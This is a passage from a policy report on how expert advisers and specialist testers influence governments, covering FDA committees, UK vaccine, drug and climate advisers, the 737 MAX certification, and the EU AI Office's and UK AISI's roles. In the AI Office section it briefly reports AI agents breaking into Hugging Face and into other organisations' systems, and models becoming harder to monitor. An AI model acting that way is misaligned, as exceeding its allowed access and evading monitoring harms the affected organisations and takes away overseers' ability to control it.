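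The FDA also controls what it asks its advisers. McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes* explains that the agency's reviewers first identify the questions on which they want outside help. The FDA can often choose not to hold a meeting at all, and it held 50 in 2012 but 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. If an agency asks for advice less often, its rate of agreement can stay high even as its advisers lose most of their influence.

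The FDA could also choose advisers who are likely to agree with it. About half of the voters at 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021 were temporary members, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's later action in 87.5% of cases, compared with 80.7% for permanent members. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so the figures give little support to the idea that the FDA chooses temporary members for this reason.

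These rates are a poor guide to how often governments will follow AI testers' advice. A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug, so every committee vote on a new drug informs a decision the agency has to make. An AI developer in Britain or the United States needs no such approval, so officials can fail to act on a worrying finding without ever rejecting it. The committees also vote yes or no, which is the least vague kind of advice.

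### Vaccines and illegal drugs in Britain

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) advises on which vaccines the National Health Service should offer. Under *The Health Protection (Vaccination) Regulations 2009*, the Health Secretary must arrange, so far as is reasonably practicable, for some of its recommendations to take effect in England. The duty covers only recommendations for a new national vaccination programme or a change to an existing one. They must also answer a question that the Health Secretary referred to the committee, rest on an assessment showing that the vaccine is cost-effective, and not relate to travel or occupational health. *The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination* describes everything else the committee decides as "merely advisory". The duty took effect on 1 April 2009, and a 2013 order made after a health service reorganisation amended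 the regulations without repealing them.

Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the UK Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before moving a drug between the classes that set the maximum penalties, but does not have to follow its advice. In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in class C, the lowest. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it up to class B in January 2009. That October her successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed the council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, who had argued in public that cannabis did less harm than alcohol or tobacco. Johnson said that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Several council members resigned in protest.

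The regulations probably explain only part of the JCVI's stronger position. A Health Secretary who fears the committee's answer can avoid the duty by not referring the question. The cost-effectiveness test also settles in advance how much money a given gain in health is worth, which is much of what ministers might otherwise argue about. Drug classification has no agreed test of that kind. Ministers use drug classes to express disapproval as well as to reflect harm, and scientists have no special standing to say how strongly the state should disapprove of cannabis.

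Ministers also chose where to bind themselves to expert advice. A government is more willing to accept a duty to follow experts if it expects to agree with them, as the theory of delegation predicts. Ministers would therefore tend to agree with binding advice even if the duty changed nothing. If Parliament had made the ACMD's advice on cannabis binding, ministers would quite possibly have asked it fewer questions or changed the law.

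The duty should matter most where a Health Secretary has no objection to a vaccine but money or administration gets in the way. The duty gives individuals a right they can enforce in court, so delay carries a legal risk. For AI, a rule that triggers safeguards once a model passes an agreed test of cyber abilities would resemble the vaccine case. A recommendation to hold back a popular product because its dangers outweigh its benefits would be closer to the cannabis case, and a government would be far less likely to bind itself to follow such advice.

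### Climate targets and climate policies

The Climate Change Committee (CCC), an independent body created by the Climate Change Act 2008, gives two kinds of advice, with very different results. It recommends carbon budgets, the five-year legal limits on British emissions that Parliament sets about 12 years ahead. It also reports each year on progress and recommends policies. The government must respond to these reports but need not follow the recommendations.

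Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, reviewed what happened to the CCC's main recommendations on targets from 2008 to 2016. Of the five decisions they list, Parliament followed the advice fully in three and partly in two. For example, it adopted the recommended cut of 57% by 2030 but left out emissions from international shipping. (Fankhauser is a former member of the CCC, which the report discloses.)

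The pattern has outlasted the political consensus behind the Act. In June 2026 the government proposed an 87% cut in UK emissions by 2040, in line with the CCC's advice (Beament, *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*). MPs approved it by a comfortable majority even though the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*).

Advice on policies has fared much worse. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, classified the government's written responses to 592 of the 700 recommendations in the CCC's progress reports from 2009 to 2020. The government accepted 23%. More detailed counts appear in the doctoral thesis behind the article, Dudley (2023), in *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020*. Of the 592 recommendations, the government accepted 134, rejected 279 and gave a non-committal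 answer to 179. It accepted only 12 in full, which is 2% of all the recommendations and 9% of those it accepted. (CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, wrongly gives 2% as the share of accepted recommendations.)

The rate also fell over time. In 2009–2011 the government accepted 43% of the recommendations on cutting emissions. In 2012–2020 it accepted 18%, including just one of 48 in 2019. A founding member of the CCC told Dudley that the early years had been a "honeymoon period". Afterwards political support weakened, and the committee moved from electricity to harder problems such as heating buildings.

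Dudley's figures for how often the government accepted the CCC's recommendations could be too high or too low. She counted a reply as a partial rejection if the government claimed that existing policies already did what the CCC wanted, and some of those claims may have been true. She also counted some replies as partial acceptances when the government was acting on another body's advice. For example, it answered a recommendation on fuel poverty by pointing to a separate review.

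The government's own figure is much higher. In 2023 it said it was acting on 85% of the CCC's priority recommendations, though mainly through commitments it had already made, according to ICE's *UK govt response to net zero lacks clarity urgency*. The years and the sets of recommendations differ, but much of the gap between 85% and 23% probably comes from how each side counts existing policy. Anyone measuring how often ministers follow AI testers would face the same problem, and ministers would have every reason to choose the method that gives the higher figure.

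The same government will accept the CCC's targets but turn down its policies. An official told Dudley that setting an overall target was a lot easier than agreeing to specific measures. A target also falls due long after the ministers who set it have left office, whereas a ban or a subsidy creates problems for them while they are still there. The Act requires a vote on each carbon budget by a fixed date, so a government can't leave the CCC's advice on the budget unanswered.

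Dudley's statistical analysis of individual recommendations supports this. Among recommendations on cutting emissions, those with a numerical target or a deadline had less than half the odds of acceptance of those without. Recommendations that cut across sectors had more than four times the odds of those about a single sector. (If a single-sector recommendation had a 20% chance of acceptance, a cross-sector one would have a slightly over 50% chance, not 80%.) Advice to a department with no formal responsibility for the CCC had twice the odds of rejection. Among recommendations on adapting to a warmer climate, repeated ones did better than new ones, though the sample had only 108 cases.

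Advisers could misuse these results by dropping deadlines and writing in general terms, which may raise their acceptance rate because they are asking for less. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* suggests naming one addressee and asking for one action. This makes it easier to hold someone to account, but neither feature made acceptance significantly more likely in Dudley's models. Her interviews suggest that support from outside groups and the government's own priorities mattered more than the CCC's wording.

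### What gives advice weight without powers

Governments can consult advisers earlier without giving them any power to decide. Most British ministries have a chief scientific adviser, usually a senior scientist, who advises on the evidence behind policy. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *The role and functions of departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2012) examined why some of these advisers had little influence. The Register's *Stop snubbing top scientists' advice, Lords tell MPs* (2012) reported that officials often consulted them when a policy was already taking shape, too late for their expertise to help. The committee's examples of sidelined advice included offshore wind, identity cards and public funding of homeopathy.

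The Lords wanted advisers to be senior enough to challenge ministers and to sit on their department's board. Chemistry World's *House of Lords says that science advisers need to be given funding* reports that they also proposed direct access to ministers, a formal role in signing off new policies and a budget for commissioning research. The sign-off role goes furthest, because an adviser who can refuse to sign can delay a policy, which is close to having the power to decide. Without a budget, an adviser has to rely on whatever evidence the department has chosen to collect.

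The inquiry drew on testimony and written submissions, and didn't compare decisions in departments where advisers had these rights with decisions elsewhere. Departments that already respect science may be the ones that give their adviser a board seat, so the seat may be more a sign of influence than a cause of it. The case for early access is stronger, because advice that arrives after a decision can't have shaped it. AI testers therefore need to see a minister's draft plans as well as a developer's model.

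A duty to respond makes it harder to ignore advice quietly. Because the UK government has to answer the CCC, it has in recent years listed each recommendation and replied to it, and Averchenkova and colleagues think the CCC's increasingly explicit reports have made those replies easier to judge. But the government only has to reply, and ministers often promise merely to "explore" or "consult on" an idea. Replies can also be slow. The government presented its response to the CCC's 2022 report on 30 March 2023 (UK government, 2023), whereas testers who find a problem three weeks before an AI model's release would need an answer within days.

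Publication lets people other than the minister use the advice. Averchenkova and colleagues counted 856 mentions of the CCC and its subcommittee in Parliament between December 2008 and May 2018. Labour, which spent most of that period in opposition, made about 60% of those in the House of Commons, where no Prime Minister had mentioned the committee. The count measures the committee's visibility and doesn't show that it changed decisions, but it does show that independent analysis is useful chiefly to politicians who want to press the government to do more. The FDA's committees normally have to meet in public, which sometimes brings out trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. Advisers who publicly contradict a minister risk dismissal if that minister can remove them, as Nutt's case shows.

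Advice also carries more weight when decision-makers need support to defend a decision. The FDA pointed to its advisers' supportive votes when it authorised a Covid-19 vaccine for children and when it moved to withdraw Makena, a drug given during pregnancy. When it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against a nearly unanimous vote, the controversy damaged its reputation. Some British officials told Dudley that they had used the CCC's recommendations in arguments with other departments, particularly when asking the Treasury for money. The CCC had no power over the Treasury, but officials who already wanted to act could cite it as an independent authority.

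Political cover from expert advice doesn't help a minister who wants to do the opposite of what the experts recommend, as the Home Secretaries did over cannabis. UK AISI's findings are therefore likely to have the most influence on a minister who is already inclined to ask for a delay and needs a reason that neither the company nor the Treasury can easily dismiss.

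## What happens when specialists work inside a regulator?

Regulators have less freedom than ministers to do nothing when they receive unwelcome advice, because a company may be waiting for their permission or a court may later ask why they didn't act. But specialists inside regulators rarely make the final decision, so their influence depends on how much of that decision their work has settled before someone more senior signs it.

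### From a demand for data to an appeal

A typical case begins when the regulator demands test results, designs or internal records that a company is legally required to hand over. Specialists usually help draft the request, since a manager seldom knows which file would reveal a fault. They review what arrives, perhaps run their own tests, and recommend an action. A senior official or a board of commissioners then decides. If the company appeals, a court checks whether the regulator had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and had evidence for its conclusion.

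Managers can usually override a specialist's recommendation, but they can't always ignore or rewrite the technical work behind it. American drug law is an unusually clear example. Since 1962 the FDA has needed "substantial evidence" that a drug works before approving it, so a manager who wants to approve a drug over a reviewer's objection must argue that the evidence meets that test. Since 2007 the law has also barred managers from altering a finished review. They may reach the opposite conclusion, but the file must record the disagreement and its resolution.

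Courts protect an overruled specialist less than one might expect. Judges often defer to a regulator's expertise, but legally the regulator's view is the view of the official who made the decision. A specialist's dissenting memo mostly helps whoever sues the regulator, as evidence that the official disregarded the facts.

### How FDA reviewers gained their authority

FDA reviewers gained much of their authority when the law stopped treating the agency's silence as approval. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, thought the safety data were poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her. By the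 time Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. That October Congress ended approval by default and required proof that new drugs work.

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces the agency's later influence to both this veto and the reputation the agency gained from cases like Kelsey's. Companies plan their trials years ahead around what they expect reviewers to accept, and they drop some drugs without applying. FDA staff also define the terms people use to discuss drug testing. The division of clinical trials into three phases, for example, comes from rules the agency issued in 1963. Because no commissioner can read every application, reviewers have the real authority that Aghion and Tirole expect subordinates to have under a busy superior.

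Carpenter works mainly from archives and history, which can't separate the effect of the FDA's veto from the effect of its reputation. Time pressure also weakens reviewers, whatever their reputation. In 1992 the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions in return for fees from companies. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before the target date later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, and the authors corrected some of it but kept their conclusion. The American AI Security Act would put testers under more pressure, because a late review could not delay a release.

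### Aducanumab

The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 shows that managers can overrule reviewers even at the FDA. Biogen, the manufacturer, had stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial declined slightly more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA's statistical reviewer concluded that the evidence did not show the drug worked, though clinical reviewers were more favourable.

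Senior officials then granted accelerated approval instead. The drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and they judged this reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA had told its outside advisers some months earlier that it was not relying on amyloid as evidence of benefit. The head of the agency's statistics office also opposed accelerated approval. The original legal test had given the statisticians a strong position, but managers bypassed it by applying a different test.

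The managers may have made an honest scientific judgement. In 2022 lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline in a large trial, which gave some support to their belief that removing amyloid helps patients but did not prove that aducanumab worked. However, a congressional staff report in December 2022 called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and counted at least 115 contacts between the FDA and Biogen in one year. The statisticians were overruled, but they had put their objections in writing, and these became public. After the approval, Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, restricted payment for the drug largely to patients in trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

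### The 737 MAX

No new airliner may carry passengers in the US until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. But the agency has long delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees, who act on its behalf. Boeing had a unit of these employees for the 737 MAX. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after a flight-control system called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

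During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one integrated function in its certification documents. An engineer who read only some of those documents could easily have missed how powerful MCAS had become.

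*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) gives the most damaging account. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated wrongly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, although some of the Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf knew of it. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they perceived potential undue pressure.

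The committee also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, once over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris and once over lightning protection on the 787. Neither dispute played a part in the crashes. The FAA's engineers mostly lacked the facts about MCAS that would have led them to object, so a stronger right to object would have done little to help.

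An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical in January 2020 and considered delegation sound in principle. Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over who serves in the company units and made it unlawful for a manager to interfere with the units' work.

### How court defeats strengthened economists

Economists gained influence at the European Commission after judges threw out some of its merger decisions. In 2002 an EU court annulled three of the Commission's merger prohibitions (Airtours and First Choice, Schneider and Legrand, Tetra Laval and Sidel), partly because it found the economic evidence weak. In 2003 the Commission appointed its first chief competition economist, Lars-Hendrik Röller, and gave him a small team, most of whom had doctorates. The team works on individual cases, and the chief economist can give an independent opinion to the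 head of the competition department and the commissioner. Neither has to follow it, but both know that judges may later examine the same evidence.

The Commission blocked five mergers in 2001 and only four in the ten years from 2003 to 2012. The economists may have weeded out weak cases, or the defeats may have made the Commission reluctant to block mergers. A new merger law in 2004 also makes the two periods harder to compare. A 2017 ruling shows more directly how much the technical work had come to matter. The court annulled the prohibition of UPS's bid for TNT because the Commission had relied on an economic model without showing UPS the final version.

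The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, suffered a similar defeat in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* in July 2011. An appeals court struck down a rule that would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate directors, because the SEC had not properly assessed the rule's economic effects. In March 2012, the SEC issued guidance that made economists full members of rule-writing teams from the start. Jerry Ellig, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, scored rules from before and after the guidance and found that the economic analysis had improved but still had large gaps. Critics such as the law professor James Cox thought the court had demanded more analysis than Congress ever had. The ruling raised the economists' standing, but it also gave companies a new way to defeat rules they disliked.

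Specialists can gain standing by saving their employer from defeat in court only if the employer makes binding decisions that somebody can challenge. Specialists in the EU AI Office can gain standing this way, but those in UK AISI and CAISI can't, because neither body makes such decisions about models.

### Who holds the EU AI Office's powers

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and is not a separate legal entity. A European Commission (2026) recruitment notice describes it as a directorate of the digital policy department, which answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The Commission lists six units and two advisers in the directorate. AI Safety is a separate unit from Regulation and Compliance, and other units promote AI in industry, health and robotics, so the directorate both regulates the AI industry and promotes it. Of about 140 staff in 2026, 40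 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The EU AI Office's safety unit had no head until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who has spent two decades in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). A policy official therefore manages the testers, some of whom came from Google and UK AISI (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist, has since become Lead Scientific Adviser and supports the Office's assessment of models (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

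The Office also has an outside Scientific Panel of 60 experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Unlike the FDA's advisory committees, which answer the agency's questions, the panel can issue an alert about a model on its own initiative. An alert needs a simple majority of members, while a third can authorise a request for information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but doesn't require it to.

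National governments influenced who sits on the panel. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, complained that they had pressed for at least one expert from each EU country and for 80% of the seats to go to people from the EU and four neighbouring states. He doubted that every small country had a suitable candidate. The final list still includes leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, though the quotas may have excluded other specialists.

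The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can examine a model itself if the developer's answers to a request for information are inadequate. The Commission can demand access to the model's source code and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. It may also appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months.

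After an evaluation, the Commission can demand safeguards or, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but must first give the provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if it has initial evidence of an infringement and of a risk of serious damage. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

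The default remains very different from the one that made FDA reviewers powerful:

| Stage | FDA and a new drug | EU AI Office and an advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The company has to wait for approval | The developer may release the model unless the Commission intervenes |
| Data | The company submits them to get approval | The Commission requests what it needs beyond routine reports |
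| Technical review | FDA reviewers, whose finished reviews managers may not alter | Commission staff or outside experts |
| Decision | Senior FDA officials | The Commission |
| Staff's reasoning | Largely public once the FDA approves a new drug | Internal documents stay closed, even to the developer |

An unconvinced FDA reviewer can hold up a drug by asking for more data, but an unconvinced tester at the AI Office has to persuade superiors to act, and the developer can keep selling in the meantime.

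The AI Act gives these powers to "the Commission", which entrusts the daily work to the AI Office. Legally, decisions therefore rest with the 27 politically appointed commissioners, who take major ones together and can delegate lesser ones to a single commissioner or to senior officials. The published procedure doesn't specify who would sign an order for access to a model or a demand for new safeguards. Technical staff probably have the most influence over what to ask and how to test, and the least over whether to fine an American company or withdraw its product. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) points out that the new powers could worsen already tense relations with American developers. Commissioners will weigh that risk alongside the test results.

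### The AI Office since August 2026

The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date is probably that of the announcement, because it was a Saturday and Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that some ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 others about copyright and training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

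The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The Office also sent guidance on how outside testing should work. If developers adopt it, the Office's specialists will have changed how companies test models without a formal decision, much as FDA staff did with the phases of drug trials. No developer has publicly said that it changed its tests because of the guidance.

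The questions followed the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. Officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Her own outlet had not verified the report. If it is right, this is the clearest known case of the Office's staff refusing to rely on what a developer volunteered. In the same position, CAISI and UK AISI could only have asked the companies to volunteer more.

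Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The exemption would be harder to invoke if the model was already on sale in Europe when the developer tested it. Specialists in a regulator can therefore find that their most worrying evidence is about something the regulator has no power over. A body that works by voluntary agreement does not have this legal limit.

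On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The FAA's engineers lacked information that Boeing had, whereas the AI Office may sometimes need information that nobody has yet and that it could get only by testing. In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

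According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The European Commission says the Scientific Panel had discussed that subject four weeks earlier, at a special meeting on 9 October. The panel may have prompted the question, but the subject was also in the news, and confirming the link would require the minutes.

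By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any model evaluations under the new procedure, or any formal proceedings or fines against a model developer. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Boeing's certification failed at a similar point, the verification of the company's own claims.

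Nobody outside the Commission knows whether the safety unit has recommended anything stronger than questions, or whether a superior has rejected such a recommendation. Outsiders are unlikely to find out soon, because under the procedural rules even a company facing a fine has no right to see the Commission's internal documents or the Scientific Panel's correspondence. An objection like the one from the FDA's statisticians could therefore stay in the file without outsiders seeing it.

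## What happens when specialists work inside a ministry?

Specialists in a ministry usually lack a regulator's powers, but they work near the people who draft laws and budgets, so they may hear of a plan while it can still be changed. Working close to politicians could make them less willing to report bad news, however. The most direct evidence on this comes from Norway, where researchers have surveyed government officials once a decade.

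### Ministries and agencies in Norway

Egeberg and Trondal's *Political Leadership and Bureaucratic Autonomy* uses surveys from 1986, 1996 and 2006 to compare officials in Norwegian ministries with officials in the separately run agencies under them. The surveys went to all ministry officials in graduate-level posts with at least a year's service, and to a random third of their counterparts in agencies. In 2006, 1,874 ministry officials (a 67% response rate) and 1,452 agency officials (59%) replied.

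The officials used a five-point scale to rate how much importance they gave to various signals and considerations in their work. The table shows the share who rated signals from the cabinet, the minister or the minister's political deputy as fairly or very important.

| Officials in 2006 | Ministry | Agency | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 67% | 22 |
| Spend much time on laws and regulations | 96% | 76% | 20 |
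| Spend little time on them | 85% | 59% | 26 |
| Work in a field with much public debate | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| Work in a field with less debate | 80% | 64% | 16 |
| Senior | 94% | 73% | 21 |
| Junior | 82% | 62% | 20 |

Senior officials, officials who draft laws and officials in contested fields all pay more attention to ministers than their colleagues do. The gap between ministries and agencies is still 16 to 26 points within each row, so it isn't simply a result of ministries employing more such people. Where an official works also matters in a regression that includes all four factors. Working in a ministry or an agency has a standardised coefficient of 0.25, close to that of public debate (0.28) and about twice those of rank and law-drafting. Together the factors explain 24% of the variation in the answers, so people in the same kind of organisation still differ a good deal.

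In 2006, 95% of ministry officials and 94% of agency officials called professional considerations important. Nobody asked either group which they would put first if professional considerations conflicted with the minister's wishes. An AI safety tester would face that conflict when a test result displeased the minister. Earlier research summarised by Egeberg and Trondal suggests that in such conflicts, agency officials tend to favour professional considerations, while ministry officials give top priority to the minister alongside their professional concerns.

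The same research found that agency officials have relatively little contact with their minister, other ministries or parliament. For AI testers, the trade-off is that a ministry gives them more chances to influence a decision, while an agency gives them more room to reach their own view. However, the surveys measured only how much officials listen to ministers, not how much ministers listen to officials. The claim about influence in a ministry is therefore based on how much contact officials have, not on any measured effect on decisions.

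An agency that gains independence from ministers may also come under more influence from the groups its work affects. In 2006, 77% of agency officials said signals from users, clients and affected parties were important, compared with 67% of ministry officials. Developers are the group most affected by an AI testing agency, and they also decide whether it gets a model to test.

Between 1986 and 2006 the gap between ministries and agencies narrowed from 37 points to 22, because agency officials became more attentive to politicians. Egeberg and Trondal think that growing public debate is the likely reason, since the share of agency officials who reported much debate in their field rose from 29% to 46%. Their own figures suggest that this is only part of it. In 1986 debate raised attentiveness in agencies from 47% to 67%, so moving another 17% of officials into contested fields would add three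 or four points to the average, which actually rose by 14. (The 1986 survey put the question only to officials with some discretion, so the years aren't perfectly comparable.)

Ministers who want an agency's expertise without losing control of the agency can set up a ministry team that covers the same subject. In 2006, 72% of agency officials with such a counterpart called political signals important, compared with 47% of those without one. Ministries probably create these teams for subjects that ministers already care about, which would exaggerate the teams' apparent effect. The effect is also smaller in a regression that controls for public debate, tasks and rank. Still, a testing agency whose parent ministry has a large AI policy team is likely to be less independent than its legal status suggests.

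Physical distance seems to matter much less. For *Agencification and Location*, Egeberg and Trondal (2010) surveyed Norwegian agency officials and found that an agency's location had little effect on its autonomy, influence or coordination with other bodies. A government could therefore probably put its testers near a university or a developer's offices without losing much, as long as the reporting line stayed the same.

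All of this evidence comes from officials' own accounts of their behavior. Officials who think they are supposed to heed the minister may report that they do, and ministry officials have more reason to think this than agency officials. Norway also has unusually high trust between ministries and agencies, and politicians there normally stay out of senior appointments. An agency might protect its staff less in a country where a new government replaces agency heads, as in the United States.

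The protection has limits even in Norway. *The Demise of an Agency Director* (Christensen and Lægreid, 2020) traces a dispute at Statistics Norway, a finance ministry agency of about 850 people with a strong professional reputation going back generations. In 2015 the agency got a director from outside who, unlike her predecessors, was not a macroeconomist. The next year she began a reorganisation that would change the research department. She believed that this was her job and that the ministry supported her. The finance minister maintained that the ministry had warned her early on that the changes would undermine the agency's mission to society. The director resigned in November 2017.

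Norwegian agencies normally decide their own internal organisation unless a change is large or controversial, and the minister made the final decision on whether this change was an exception. An AI testing agency could have a similar dispute if it closed a team whose results its ministry relied on.

### Economists in finance ministries

Johan Christensen, a political scientist, has studied influence in the other direction, from specialists to policy. *The Power of Economists within the State* (2017) compares tax reform in New Zealand, Ireland, Norway and Denmark, drawing on interviews with about 80 people involved in policy-making. From the 1980s, many economists advised governments to tax a broad range of income and spending at lower rates, with fewer exemptions. He wanted to find out why some governments took this advice much further than others.

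New Zealand and Ireland show the sharpest contrast. Economists dominated New Zealand's Treasury, and when a new government took office in 1984, they had a programme of market reforms ready. Within five years the government introduced a broad sales tax, removed many tax concessions and cut the top rate of income tax from 66% to 33%. In Ireland, generalists ran the Department of Finance. A tax commission recommended a broad-based system in the early 1980s, but governments did not adopt most of its proposals and kept the special reliefs. Christensen concluded that economists' ideas had the most influence where economists held powerful positions inside the state.

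Several other explanations fit the same facts. New Zealand had a currency crisis in 1984, a finance minister who wanted radical change, and an electoral system that usually gave one party control of a single-chamber parliament. Irish governments were often coalitions, and their industrial policy relied on low taxes to attract foreign manufacturers. Politicians who favour market reforms may also promote economists, which would make the economists' strength partly a result of the policy. Four countries are too few to separate these causes statistically, so the argument depends on how well the interviews and documents show economists shaping particular reforms.

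The Irish government had expert advice from its commission but, according to Christensen, lacked a group of officials inside the ministry who believed in the advice and could turn it into a bill. A testing institute outside a ministry might likewise produce excellent reports that no policy official is equipped to use.

Economists had two advantages that AI specialists mostly lack. They agreed on a fairly specific set of proposals, whereas AI testers who agree on what a model did can still disagree about what the law should require. They also worked in finance ministries, which control other ministries' budgets, while a science or technology ministry has to persuade its colleagues. UK AISI's former host was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Dunlop defends the department in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute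 for Government, but accepts that it struggled at first to influence the rest of government.

### How UK AISI worked inside its ministry

UK AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and modelled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a directorate of the technology ministry. In February 2024 UK AISI reported that it had taken on 23 researchers since October and had started pre-deployment testing.

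The AI Security Institute was a directorate of the ministry, not an agency, so its staff would have counted as ministry officials in the Norwegian surveys. Ministers set its direction, including its change of name in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called its staff scientists and "not politicians", and said they were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and threats to human control. The institute had already worked on most of these subjects, so the speech probably changed its public image more than its research.

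The institute mostly left policy conclusions to others. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, makes no policy recommendations, according to DIGIT. This suits ministers, who can accept the findings without committing to a particular policy, and scientists who want to keep developers' trust. But outsiders can't tell what the institute would have advised, or whether ministers rejected its advice.

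Two of the institute's connections reached beyond the ministry. One was Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives her both titles. Her second post meant that a finding could reach Downing Street without policy officials summarising it first. A double appointment is therefore a simple way to avoid the problem of the go-between in Liang's model. But it also makes it hard to tell how much of the institute's influence came from its placement, since Leung might have had the Prime Minister's attention wherever the institute sat.

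The other connection was with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on defending their networks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. UK AISI lists joint work with the NCSC on using AI for cyber defence. The two bodies need each other because the institute can measure how well a model attacks a network, while the NCSC can reach the people who defend one. Businesses and public bodies already follow NCSC guidance, so the institute didn't have to build its own audience among groups such as hospital IT staff.

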